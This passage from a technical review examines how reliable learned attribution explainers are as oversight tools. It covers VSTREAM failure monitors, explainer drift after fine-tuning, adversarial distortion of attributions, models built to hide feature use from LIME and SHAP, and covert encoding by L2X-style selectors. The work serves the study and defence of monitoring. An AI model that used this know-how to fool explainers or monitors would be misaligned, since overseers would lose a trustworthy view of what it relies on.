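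The evidence for images is weaker. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) applies an explainer trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to ten other image collections. Its attributions beat random ones in 38 of 40 comparisons. Random attributions are easy to beat, however, and the test used only images that the predicting model had classified correctly.

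### Attribution during visual reasoning

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (April 2026) is the most detailed study of new inputs. It introduces VSTREAM, an activation-reading explainer for models that reason in text about an image. For each reasoning step, VSTREAM estimates how much the model relied on each part of the image.

VSTREAM first divides the image into 16 to 128 regions, such as an object or a block of text, by grouping patches that look similar to a separate vision model. The quantity it predicts is the effect of hiding a region. Write $y_S$ for the text of step $S$ and $R_k$ for region $k$. The effect is

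$$\Delta_k(S) = \log p(y_S \mid x) - \log p(y_S \mid x \text{ without } R_k)$$

If blocking the model's attention to a region makes a sentence half as likely, the effect is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Measuring this directly takes one extra run of the model per region.

Like AT2, VSTREAM predicts the effect of hiding regions from a weighted sum of attention, with one learned coefficient per head (1,152 for a model with 32 layers of 36 heads). It learns the coefficients the same way AT2 does, by hiding 32 random sets of regions for each of 2,000 examples. This took about 4.5 hours on one GPU.

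The trained explainer is fast enough to run live. A background process scores each finished step while the model generates the next one, which adds about 2 milliseconds per token, compared with 150 for hiding every region in turn. At those speeds, the time saved makes up for the training time after roughly 110,000 tokens, or about 55 reasoning traces of 2,000 tokens each.

The developers tested VSTREAM on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and five types of task. The table shows results for one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Each number is a linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used this metric for AT2.

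| Trained on | Math | Science | Documents | Code | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Science | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Documents | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Code | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| General | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| All five | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| *Random scores* | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
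| *Plain gradient* | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

On the type of task it was trained on, VSTREAM scores 0.70 to 0.74. On other types it scores 0.53 to 0.65. The developers describe this as keeping 75% to 90% of the performance for most pairs of tasks, but that is too generous, because random scores already get about 0.31. (Random scores probably do this well because they are all positive, so they correctly predict that hiding more of the image has a larger effect.)

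A better measure is how much of the gain over random survives. The version trained on math scores 0.72 on math and 0.54 on documents, so it keeps

$$\frac{0.54 - 0.31}{0.72 - 0.31} \approx 56\%$$

of its gain. If we compare each transfer with a version trained on the target task, and use the random score for that task, between 54% and 84% of the gain survives, with an average of about two-thirds. The other three models show similar drops.

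In 17 of the 20 transfers, VSTREAM scores below the plain gradient, an older method that needs no training and so can't go out of date. The gradient takes over a hundred times as long to compute, but an overseer who suspects that a model has moved to a new type of task should probably use it anyway.

Training on all five types restores the accuracy. The mixture has only 400 examples of each type, so covering a new type of task takes little data once the developer knows about it. This result doesn't show that VSTREAM can handle a sixth type that nobody anticipated.

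In the developers' test, a version trained only on natural images scored 0.67 on medical scans, slightly above the best competing method at 0.66. That is better than any of the transfers in the table, even though an X-ray looks less like a photograph than a science diagram looks like a math diagram. How different two datasets look to a person therefore seems to be a poor guide to how much accuracy an explainer will lose. The only reliable way to find out is to hide some regions and measure the effects.

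### Reasoning that goes wrong

An explainer can also receive unfamiliar inputs even when the task stays the same. VSTREAM was trained only on examples that the model answered correctly, so that it would learn the attention patterns of successful reasoning. Its evaluation protocol includes the same filter, so the accuracy figures above mostly describe reasoning that led to correct answers, although an overseer is more interested in the model's errors.

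VSTREAM's developers measured how much of the variation in actual effects its predictions explain ($R^2$) at each stage of the reasoning. $R^2$ stays stable when the final answer is correct, but starts to fall after about 20% of the reasoning when the answer is wrong. The developers present this fall as an early warning that the model is about to fail.

VSTREAM was trained only on successful reasoning, so it would probably do worse on failed reasoning, and its developers acknowledge that it may be less well calibrated there. The fall could therefore mean that models use images differently when they fail, that the explainer lacks training data on failures, or both. Training another version on both correct and incorrect answers would help separate these explanations. If the fall disappeared, missing data would be the likely cause. In either case, the attributions are least accurate for failures,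 which an overseer most needs to understand.

The fall in $R^2$ is also impractical as a warning, because computing $R^2$ requires the actual effects as well as the predicted ones. To measure the actual effects, a monitor has to hide regions and rerun the model for every step it checks, after which it no longer needs VSTREAM's predictions for that step. A developer could still measure $R^2$ on a small sample of answers as an occasional check.

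#### Predicting failure from the scores alone

The paper's other warning signal, tortuosity, requires no extra runs. After each reasoning step, VSTREAM gives each region a score, and these scores can be treated as the coordinates of a point that moves as the reasoning continues. Tortuosity is the total distance the point travels divided by the distance between its start and its end, so a straight path has a tortuosity of 1. For Qwen3-VL, the average was 13.7 for successful reasoning and 25.4 for failed reasoning. The developers interpret the higher average as a sign that a failing model keeps switching between parts of the image.

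Tortuosity predicts failure with an AUC of 0.69 when the reasoning is 30% complete. A randomly chosen failed case has higher tortuosity than a randomly chosen successful one 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and the overseer accepts false alarms on 10% of the correct ones. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUC of 0.69 would catch about 28% of the errors, flagging 56 wrong answers and 80 correct ones. Flagged answers would be about twice as likely to be wrong as answers chosen at random, which could help a team decide what to review first. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the monitor would catch about 3 of them and raise 99 false alarms.

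Even this modest performance may reflect the length of the reasoning more than attribution, because models tend to write more when a problem is hard for them. *U-Space* (2026) reports that length alone predicts whether text models are correct with an AUC of 0.686, close to VSTREAM's. In a comparison that controlled for length, that AUC fell to 0.524. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found AUCs for length from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended math problems and from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. These studies used different models and tasks, so they don't prove that VSTREAM's signal is just length.

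Length may contribute, however. If a point wanders at random for $n$ steps, the distance it travels grows in proportion to $n$, but its distance from the start grows only with $\sqrt{n}$, so tortuosity also grows with $\sqrt{n}$. If failed reasoning had twice as many steps, the distance traveled would double and tortuosity would rise by about 40%. In VSTREAM's data, the distance did double, from 0.003 to 0.006, while tortuosity rose by 85%. Length could plausibly account for all of the increase in distance and about half of the increase in tortuosity. A convincing test would compare failed and successful reasoning of the same length.

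A live monitor also couldn't identify the point 30% of the way through, because that depends on when the model stops. Checking after a fixed number of tokens is more practical. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses the model's uncertainty instead of attributions, and reaches an AUC of up to 0.801 by the 300th token on grade-school math problems. Early warnings may be harder to get for longer tasks. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that early uncertainty can't predict failure in agents that work through many steps, although the confidence they express at the final step can, with an average AUC of 0.85.

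VSTREAM's findings on hallucination, where a model describes something that isn't in the image, are even harder to use. In a test with 3,000 examples, attributions were slightly more concentrated on a few regions when the model hallucinated an object (0.228) than when it answered correctly (0.209). But when the paper discusses individual failures, it says attributions for hallucinated text are often diffuse and suggests using this to detect hallucination. A monitor that flagged diffuse attributions would be looking for the opposite of the measured pattern. The measured difference is also small, and a monitor based on it would have an AUC of only about 0.6.

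All these signals concern wrong answers, not reliance on improper evidence. A classifier that always identifies horses by the source tag would have very stable attributions, and its answers would usually be right. To catch it, an overseer has to check which region the attributions highlight.

### A new version of the model

So far the explained model has stayed the same. When a developer fine-tunes it, an input-only explainer keeps giving the same scores. If $g(x)$ is the explainer's output, and $\phi_{\text{old}}$ and $\phi_{\text{new}}$ are the correct attributions for the two versions, the explainer's error on the new version is

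$$\phi_{\text{new}}(x) - g(x) = \big[\phi_{\text{old}}(x) - g(x)\big] + \big[\phi_{\text{new}}(x) - \phi_{\text{old}}(x)\big]$$

The first bracket is the error the explainer already had. The second is the change in what the model relies on. The overseer wants to see this change, but the explainer's output reflects none of it.

Efficiency normalization makes a small difference here if the developer takes the required total from the new model. Suppose fine-tuning leads a résumé screener to subtract 0.20 for an applicant's gender. With ten fields on the résumé, normalization would subtract 0.02 from each field's attribution, including the nine unrelated to the change. The default version of FastSHAP doesn't make even this correction, because Jethani and colleagues take the totals from the surrogate model, which imitates the old version.

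*Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026) tracks which words a classifier relies on during fine-tuning. After each pass through the training data, it recomputes gradient attributions for the same fixed set of texts and converts them into shares of the total. Because the texts never change, any difference must come from the classifier. If a developer replaced the gradients with an input-only explainer to save time, the measured change would be zero after every pass, and the classifier would look stable even if it had switched to a shortcut.

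#### Old coefficients, new activations

An activation-reading explainer responds to only part of what fine-tuning may have changed. VSTREAM and AT2 read attention from the fine-tuned model, but their coefficients still reflect how the original model used the information from each head.

Suppose an attention head gives an applicant's pronoun a weight of 0.3, and the explainer's coefficient for that head is 2. The head then contributes 0.6 to the pronoun's score.

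| What fine-tuning changes | Contribution to the explainer's score | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The head pays twice as much attention to the pronoun | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Later layers respond twice as strongly to the head | 0.6 | 1.2 |

In the last row, the model's reliance on the pronoun has doubled, but the explainer's score is the same. Fine-tuning can easily cause either kind of change, or both at once.

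VSTREAM's developers train a separate version for each model and consider reuse across different architectures impractical. Reuse should be easier between versions of one model, because every coefficient still refers to the same head. All four of their models put most of the weight on early to middle layers, which gives some reason for optimism, since two versions of one model probably have more in common than four different architectures do. But the weight could still fall on different heads within those layers.

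#### The missing measurement

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how accurate a learned explainer remains after someone fine-tunes the model it explains. The closest evidence comes from *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger et al., 2026), which trained explainers for two image classifiers, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, and then swapped the explainers. The classifiers have similar architectures but divide images into patches of different sizes. The score is the insertion area minus the deletion area, and higher is better. These two measures are similar to the inclusion and exclusion metrics used for FastSHAP.

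| Attribution method | Classifier tested | Made for this classifier | Made for the other one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned explainer | ViT-B/16 | 0.715 | 0.650 |
| Learned explainer | ViT-B/32 | 0.723 | 0.683 |
| Separate optimization for each image | ViT-B/16 | 0.624 | 0.473 |
| Separate optimization for each image | ViT-B/32 | 0.708 | 0.612 |

The learned explainers lost only 9% and 6% of their scores. Schinagl and colleagues conclude that a trained explainer is a good starting point for explaining a related model. Three rounds of refinement using the new classifier's gradients raised the scores to 0.739 and 0.737, but increased the time per image from 0.016 seconds to about half a second.

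The small loss is less reassuring for oversight. The test only included correctly classified images, where both classifiers probably relied on the object itself, so an explainer that just outlined the object would transfer very well. Attributions optimized separately for each image are fitted to one classifier's response to that image, and they lost 24% and 14% when swapped. The learned explainers may transfer better partly because they capture less of what is peculiar to each classifier. If fine-tuning taught one of these classifiers to recognize horses by a source tag, the old explainer would presumably keep highlighting the horse.

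To run the missing experiment, a developer could fine-tune a model to rely on a known feature, such as gender, saving several versions as it changes, and compare the old explainer's scores with the features' measured effects in each version. With 100 examples and 32 random sets of hidden features per example, each version would need only about 3,200 runs, 5% of the number VSTREAM's training takes.

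A developer could use the same check to decide when to retrain. With 1,000 training examples, VSTREAM reaches 95% of the performance it gets with 10,000, but with 100 it reaches only 65%, so full retraining takes a couple of hours on one GPU. That is practical for each new release of a model, but far too slow to repeat after every update while the model is still being trained.

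## How much can small, deliberate changes distort an attribution?

New tasks and fine-tuning can make an explainer inaccurate by accident, but some people have a reason to make one inaccurate on purpose. Someone who submits a document to an AI system may want to hide which part of it determined the output, but can only change the input. A company that sells a résumé screener may want it to pass an audit, and can change the model itself. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) surveys more than 50 papers and sorts the attacks by whether they change the data, the model or both.

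Small changes to an input can almost completely replace a gradient attribution without changing the prediction. Attributions based on hiding features have some mathematical protection against this. The few direct tests of learned explainers suggest that these explainers are roughly as easy to distort as other methods.

### Why gradients can move when the prediction doesn't

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) found pairs of images that look the same to a person and get the same label from a classifier, but have very different attributions. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed that an attacker can choose the new attribution in advance. In one example, a slightly altered photograph of a dog produced the attribution map of a cat photograph. They tested six attribution methods,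 including integrated gradients, on 100 images each. The altered images all kept their original class, and the classifier's outputs typically changed by only about 0.001.

All the inputs that produce the same output form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient always points at right angles to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the direction of the gradient, and so the attributions based on it, without changing the output.

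A small change in the input can move all the credit from one feature to another without changing the output. The function $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ outputs 1.00 at both (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00), but the gradient gives all the credit to the first feature at the first point and to the second feature at the second. The gradient jumps because the function has a kink where $x_1 = x_2$. Many neural networks have a huge number of such kinks because they use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the kinks between them.

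Dombrowski and colleagues prove a limit on how far the gradient can turn if the network uses softplus, a rounded version of ReLU:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

Let $n$ be the gradient rescaled to length 1, and let $p$ and $p_0$ be two nearby inputs with the same output. Then

$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\, d(p, p_0)$$

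where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature of the surface in that area, $d$ is the distance between the inputs along the surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The result also requires that the gradient never gets too close to zero. A large $\beta$ makes softplus nearly identical to ReLU, and the limit becomes too loose to be useful. A small $\beta$ rounds off the kinks.

This suggests defending the attributions by leaving the classifier unchanged but computing them on a copy that uses softplus with a $\beta$ of around 1. In the example, the first feature's share of the credit then falls from 50.25% to 49.75% instead of from 100% to 0%. On the altered photographs, this smoothing recovered the original attribution maps, and it remained substantially more robust than the unsmoothed methods even when the attack took the smoothing into account. SmoothGrad, an older method that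 averages attributions over 10 to 50 noisy copies of the input, gave similar protection but used more compute than the softplus method, which takes one forward and one backward pass.

The drawback of smoothing is that the smoothed copy is a slightly different function. At the input (1, 0), a small change in the second feature has no effect on the maximum, but the smoothed gradient still gives that feature 27% of the credit. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, object that explaining a different network from the one that classifies defeats the purpose. This objection seems too strong if an overseer wants to know how the model behaves in the general area of an input, because an exact gradient near a kink describes only a tiny region. But it is right if the overseer wants to know how the model responds to very small changes.

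### Limits for attributions based on hiding features

Shapley values change much less in the same example. With a baseline of zero, the two features get 0.505 and 0.495 at the first input, and 0.495 and 0.505 at the second.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove more general limits. They assume the model has a finite Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest possible ratio of a change in output to the change in input that caused it. If $L$ is 2, moving the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.2.

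Suppose the baseline is fixed and the input moves by a distance $\delta$. Hiding features can only remove differences between the old and new inputs, so the value of any subset changes by at most $L\delta$. A feature's Shapley value is an average of differences between two such values, so it changes by at most $2L\delta$. The Euclidean distance between the old and new vectors of $d$ scores is therefore at most $2\sqrt{d}\,L\,\delta$. For the two inputs above, $L$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 0.014, so the limit is 0.04, while the actual change is 0.014.

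A similar argument covers changes to the model. The table gives the limits for Shapley values, which also hold for Banzhaf values and for removing one feature at a time.

| How features are hidden | Limit when the input changes by $\delta$ | Limit when the model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline or interventional average | $2\sqrt{d}\,L\,\delta$ | $2\sqrt{d}$ × largest difference in output on any input |
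| Conditional average | $2\sqrt{d}\,(L + 2BM)\,\delta$ | $2\sqrt{d}$ × largest difference in output on realistic inputs |

$B$ is the largest output the model can produce, which is 1 for a probability. $M$ measures how quickly the likely values of the hidden features change when the visible ones do. It matters because a small change to the visible features can bring a different set of examples into the conditional average. If the features are independent, $M$ is zero. For two standardized features that follow a joint bell curve with a correlation of 0.99, $M$ is about 5. With $L$ and $B$ both equal to 1, the conditional limit is then about 11 times as high as the interventional one. For some kinds of data no finite $M$ exists, so the theorem sets no limit.

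Even the lower limits are usually too loose to reassure an overseer. For an image with 196 regions, $2\sqrt{d}$ is 28. If $L$ is 1, the limit allows a change of size 0.1 to move the Shapley values by up to 2.8, although their sum is a difference between two probabilities and so can't exceed 1. The Lipschitz constant of a large network is also hard to calculate. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are often too conservative because they cover the worst case over all inputs.

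The theory is more useful as a guide to what makes attributions stable, and it implies that stability depends mainly on the model. When Lin and colleagues trained networks with increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to lower $L$, the Shapley values became more stable under small input changes.

The limits also assume that the attributions are exact, which is rarely true in practice. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) reports experiments in which methods that query the model on altered inputs were less stable than gradient methods, the reverse of what the $\max$ example suggests. Sampling noise is a likely reason, and a learned explainer avoids it when it scores an input.

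### Models that hide what they use

A developer who compresses a model can use the limits for model changes to bound the effect on its attributions. If compression never changes an output by more than 0.01, the Shapley values of ten features move by at most $2\sqrt{10} \times 0.01$, or 0.063. An input-only explainer trained on the original model would gain at most that much error when applied to the compressed one.

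For a fixed baseline or the interventional average, the limit on distortion depends on every possible input, including combinations of values that no real applicant could have. Tests on real applicants therefore can't rule out a large difference elsewhere. Researchers have built models that use sensitive features but whose sampled LIME and SHAP explanations hide this.

FastSHAP's default surrogate model offers some protection because it learns only from the explained model's outputs on real inputs, so the explained model's behavior on impossible applicants doesn't affect the surrogate. Lin and colleagues cite Frye and colleagues' finding that the conditional average can expose features hidden in this way.

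However, using a surrogate replaces some of these problems with others. Like ExplainerPFN, it can't distinguish between two models that give the same outputs on realistic inputs. An auditor can learn that information about gender probably affects the decision, but not whether the model uses gender itself or a field that always reveals it. The conditional average is also easier to distort through the input, as the $2BM$ term indicates. And because the surrogate is a neural network with its own kinks, the limit for an exact conditional average doesn't apply to it. An auditor who distrusts the company that built the model still has good reason to use a surrogate, but a surrogate helps less if the main concern is the people submitting inputs.

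### What a learned explainer adds

A learned explainer can fail in two ways when the input changes. Its scores can move when the correct attribution doesn't, or stay put when the correct attribution moves. Write $g$ for the explainer, $\phi$ for the reference attribution, $x$ for the original input and $x'$ for the changed one. The error at $x'$ is no larger than the sum of three distances:

$$\|g(x') - \phi(x')\| \;\le\; \|g(x') - g(x)\| + \|g(x) - \phi(x)\| + \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|$$

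If $K_g$ and $K_\phi$ are the Lipschitz constants of the explainer and the reference attribution, this becomes

$$\text{error at } x' \;\le\; \text{error at } x + (K_g + K_\phi)\,\|x' - x\|$$

For example, suppose the explainer is off by 0.02 at the original input, $K_g$ is 3 and $K_\phi$ is 1. After a change of size 0.05, the error could be as high as 0.02 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.22, eleven times the original. Lin and colleagues' result gives $K_\phi = 2\sqrt{d}\,L$ when the reference is an exact Shapley value. For plain gradients of a ReLU network, no finite $K_\phi$ exists, because the gradient jumps.

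Ordinary training does nothing to keep $K_g$ small. The explainer is a neural network, so an attacker may find an input change that moves its scores even if the explained model responds to both inputs the same way. A developer can estimate $K_g$ by making small changes and dividing the change in the scores by the change in the input, as *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) does for several explanation methods. Such an estimate can show that an explainer is unstable but can't prove that it is stable, since the worst change may not be among those tried. The formula is also awkward for text, which has no natural small step because words are replaced whole.

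#### Stable but wrong

An explainer that gives every input the same scores has a $K_g$ of zero but is useless, so the explainer with the smallest $K_g$ isn't necessarily the best. Lin and colleagues make the same point about attribution methods in general, noting that a method that always outputs zeros is perfectly robust.

An accurate attribution sometimes has to change suddenly. Suppose a résumé screener subtracts 0.3 for an applicant's gender, but only if the applicant has less than five years of experience. The correct score for gender is then −0.3 at 4.9 years and zero at 5.1. A smooth explainer might output −0.15 for both, which is stable but wrong. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) distinguishes explanations that change because the model is sensitive from those that change while the model's output stays the same. Only the second kind suggests a fault in the explainer, and even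 then the model may have reached the same output from different evidence.

An overseer should check stability and accuracy together. Training an explainer to be smoother lowers $K_g$, but it may increase the error at the original input because the explainer can no longer follow real changes in what the model uses.

### Direct tests

*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) compares the stability of CXPlain, SHAP and RISE, a method that averages the model's output over random masks. It measures stability as "astuteness", the probability that two nearby data points get attributions that differ by no more than a chosen multiple of the distance between the points. CXPlain was the most stable of the three, and limiting the Lipschitz constant of the explained model made all of them more stable.

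This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the comparison used naturally occurring data points rather than changes chosen to do the most damage. Astuteness also depends on the scale of the scores, so dividing them all by ten makes any method look more stable. CXPlain's scores sum to 1 for every input, which limits how much they can change. Khan and colleagues prove a guarantee for methods that remove one feature at a time, but it covers the formula that CXPlain is trained to imitate, not the trained network.

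The tests of deliberate changes used graph neural networks, which make predictions about items connected by links, or edges, such as products that customers buy together. An explanation lists the edges that mattered most to a prediction. PGExplainer, a learned explainer for these models, scores each edge from the model's internal representations. This makes it an activation-reading explainer, although it is trained to preserve the model's prediction rather than to copy a reference attribution.

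Li, Geisler and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, used artificial graphs with known correct explanations. They looked for small changes that would distort PGExplainer's output without changing the predicted label. The table shows one run on a graph with about 300 items, with an average of about six edges changed per explanation. Accuracy is the overlap between the reported edges and the correct ones, from 0 to 1.

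| Explainer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| GradCAM | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| GNN-LRP | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Edges chosen at random | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The changes were designed for PGExplainer, the only learned explainer tested, but the others lost just as much accuracy. This suggests that most of the weakness lies in the explained model or in the test. The last row points to the test, because the changes can't mislead a random choice of edges, yet its accuracy fell by 44%, about the same proportion as PGExplainer's. This is probably because each explainer reports the top 25% of the edges around an item, so adding edges forces it to report more wrong ones. On the five other graphs in the comparison, random choice lost 21% to 35% of its accuracy and PGExplainer lost 30% to 37%. The changes probably do distort attributions,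 but by less than the drops in accuracy suggest.

Li and colleagues also report that flipping 15 random edges had almost no effect. That comparison is less informative than it sounds, because most edges in the graph are far from the item in question. When they randomly rewired 16 edges close to the item, accuracy fell to 0.05, although a fifth of the predicted labels also changed.

The results also show that similarity between explanations is a poor measure of their accuracy. On the same graph, the deliberate changes sharply reduced accuracy, even though the old and new explanations had a cosine similarity of 97.5%. The random flips hardly reduced accuracy, despite a lower similarity of 94.5%.

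*Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) uses real data and fixes the size of each explanation, which avoids the problem with the growing list of edges. The table shows the share of edges in the original explanation that dropped out after a change that preserved the correct prediction.

| Explainer | Products: random / deliberate change | Molecules: random / deliberate change |
|---|---|---|
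| GNNExplainer | 21% / 42% | 35% / 65% |
| PGExplainer | 8% / 36% | 45% / 65% |
| GEM | 6% / 29% | 11% / 40% |

GEM is another learned explainer. Its lower numbers don't show that it is more robust, because the changes were designed for other explainers and then applied to it. For both learned explainers, deliberate changes altered the explanations more than random ones did. Real data has no known correct explanation, so these numbers measure only stability. Some edges may have dropped out of the explanations because the model really did use different ones.

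The same paper reports two defenses that did not work well. Checking for structurally unusual graphs failed because the altered graphs were more than 95% similar to the originals. Hiding the explainer's training objective from the attacker reduced PGExplainer's loss on the product data from 36% to 24%, which was still three times the effect of random changes.

None of these three studies covers text or an explainer trained to predict Shapley values. For explainers like FastSHAP and AT2, an overseer has to rely mostly on the general argument about Lipschitz constants, which gives a limit on how large the error could get but not its typical size.

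### Averaging several methods

Attackers usually target one attribution method, so averaging several may weaken the attack. Rieger and Hansen tested this on 100 images, assuming that the attacker knew exactly which methods were averaged. Averaging helped, but the attack still moved the attribution map a good part of the way toward the one the attacker wanted. The attack raised the correlation between the two maps by 0.74 to 0.82 for single methods and by 0.54 for the average of three. It raised the overlap in their top 10% of pixels by 0.40 to 0.49 for single methods and by 0.24 for the average.

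Rieger and Hansen also give a mathematical argument for averaging. If $E_1, \dots, E_J$ are the attributions from $J$ methods, $\bar{E}$ is their average and $\hat{E}$ is the correct attribution, then

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}\|E_j - \hat{E}\|^2 \;=\; \|\bar{E} - \hat{E}\|^2 + \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}\|E_j - \bar{E}\|^2$$

The last term is never negative, so the squared error of the average attribution is at most the methods' average squared error. The average attribution can still be less accurate than the best single method. For example, if the correct score is 0.5 and three methods give 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, their average is about 0.77.

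Averaging could also work for learned explainers, and CXPlain already takes the median of several networks trained on resampled data. But averaging protects best when the methods fail on different inputs, and networks trained on the same kind of labels probably share many weaknesses. In Rieger and Hansen's image tests, an attack on one method had much less effect on another, but in the graph tests, the changes designed for PGExplainer did just as much damage to GradCAM and GNN-LRP. If the explained model makes the attributions unstable, adding more explainers will help little, and training a smoother model is the more promising defense.

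## What goes wrong when explainer and predictor are trained together?

FastSHAP, AT2 and similar explainers learn to match a fixed target, such as the measured effect of hiding a set of features. Developers train other explainers without such a target, alongside a second network called the predictor, and reward both when the predictor gets the right answer from the features the explainer picked. This allows encoding, in which the explainer computes the answer itself and passes it to the predictor through its choice of features, whatever those features contain.

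### Selectors and predictors

The best-known explainers of this kind are L2X (2018) and INVASE (2019). Each has a selector, which reads the whole input $x$ and outputs a mask $s$ that keeps some features and hides the rest. The predictor sees only the masked input $m(x,s)$ and estimates the probability of each label. The label $y$ can be the correct answer or the output of a model that someone wants to explain. INVASE trains both networks to maximize

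$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log q_{\text{pred}}\big(y \mid m(x,s)\big) - \lambda\,|s|\Big]$$

where $|s|$ is the number of selected features and $\lambda$ is the cost of each one. L2X has no penalty and instead fixes the number of features in advance. Either way, the selected features are the explanation.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) tested L2X on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. When the selector could choose only one pixel, the predictor still classified 96.0% of the images correctly, close to the 97.8% that a classifier reached with the whole image. One pixel's value can't identify a digit that reliably. The selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in the pixel's position, so the predictor only had to learn which positions stood for which digit.

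### Why the shared objective favors encoding

This follows from the training objective. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution selects at most one feature per input. The proof is by counting. There are 785 masks that keep at most one of 784 pixels, and ten of them are enough to distinguish the ten digits. Selecting more pixels would increase the penalty without improving the prediction.

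A selector explaining a bank's decisions this way might show the applicant's postcode for every rejection and the phone number for every approval. An overseer would probably conclude that the bank discriminates by neighborhood, even if the bank's model ignores postcodes. The code can also convey uncertainty, because masks with up to two pixels can take 307,721 forms, enough to encode a finely graded probability instead of a single answer.

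Their other result concerns control flow features, which only determine which other features matter. Suppose a résumé screener judges men by their experience and women by their education. A selector can show only experience for men and only education for women. The predictor learns which standard to apply from which field is visible, so also showing gender would add a penalty without improving accuracy. Jethani and colleagues prove that when a decision tree generates the labels and each of its end points uses a different set of features, the best solution omits every feature that appears only at the branches. Their medical example is troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. When troponin is abnormal, a heart scan is the best guide to a patient's risk of death, while a chest X-ray may be more useful when it is normal.

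This failure is probably worse for an overseer than the single pixel. Anyone would notice something wrong with an explanation that highlights one pixel in an empty corner, but a list of sensible qualifications looks fine even when the choice of qualifications depended on gender.

### A predictor that can't learn the code

To detect encoding, Jethani and colleagues developed EVAL-X, a separate predictor trained on random subsets of features. A coin flip decides whether each feature is visible, so the choice of features contains no information about the label, and EVAL-X can only learn from their values. If trained perfectly, it outputs the true probability of each label given the visible features. (FastSHAP's surrogate works in much the same way, but imitates the explained model.) A developer then checks how well EVAL-X predicts the label from the features an explainer selected.

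REAL-X uses the same idea to train an explainer. Its predictor learns only from random subsets of features, while its selector learns to pick a few features that let the predictor perform well. The predictor never adapts to the selector, so the two can't develop a code. The table compares REAL-X on handwritten digits with BASE-X, which uses the same optimization technique but trains both networks jointly.

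| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Under EVAL-X, L2X scores about what a classifier would get by always answering "1", the most common digit. REAL-X does far better, but it also loses seven points under EVAL-X, even though its own predictor was trained in the same way. The selector has probably learned to exploit quirks of the predictor it trained with. EVAL-X may also be less reliable on inputs with only a few visible pixels, because it almost always sees about half of the pixels in training.

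When the task was to recognize an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, the three joint methods were at least 73% accurate with their own predictors but only 52% to 54% accurate with EVAL-X, which is hardly better than guessing because about half of the patients had the condition. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were sufficient for a diagnosis. REAL-X ranked best, with an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X (2.29), INVASE (2.85) and L2X (3.57). This is good evidence that REAL-X selects medically useful regions, but weaker evidence that it is useful for oversight, because radiologists would rank even an accurate explanation poorly if the model relied on a hospital's label in the corner of the image.

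To test whether explainers omit control flow features, Jethani and colleagues created three artificial datasets in which one feature's only role is to determine which formula produces the label.

| Method | How often it selected the deciding feature | Share of important features selected | Share of selected features that were irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 24–62% | 79–81% | 19–22% |
| INVASE | 38–47% | 80–86% | 1–3% |
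| BASE-X | 25–35% | 76–85% | 1–2% |
| REAL-X | 100% | 94–98% | 3–11% |

REAL-X always selected the deciding feature, but it also selected more irrelevant features than INVASE and BASE-X. These differences barely affected EVAL-X's accuracy. On the first dataset, EVAL-X was 68.6% accurate with REAL-X's selections and 68.5% accurate with BASE-X's, even though BASE-X had left out the deciding feature about two-thirds of the time.

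### A definition of encoding

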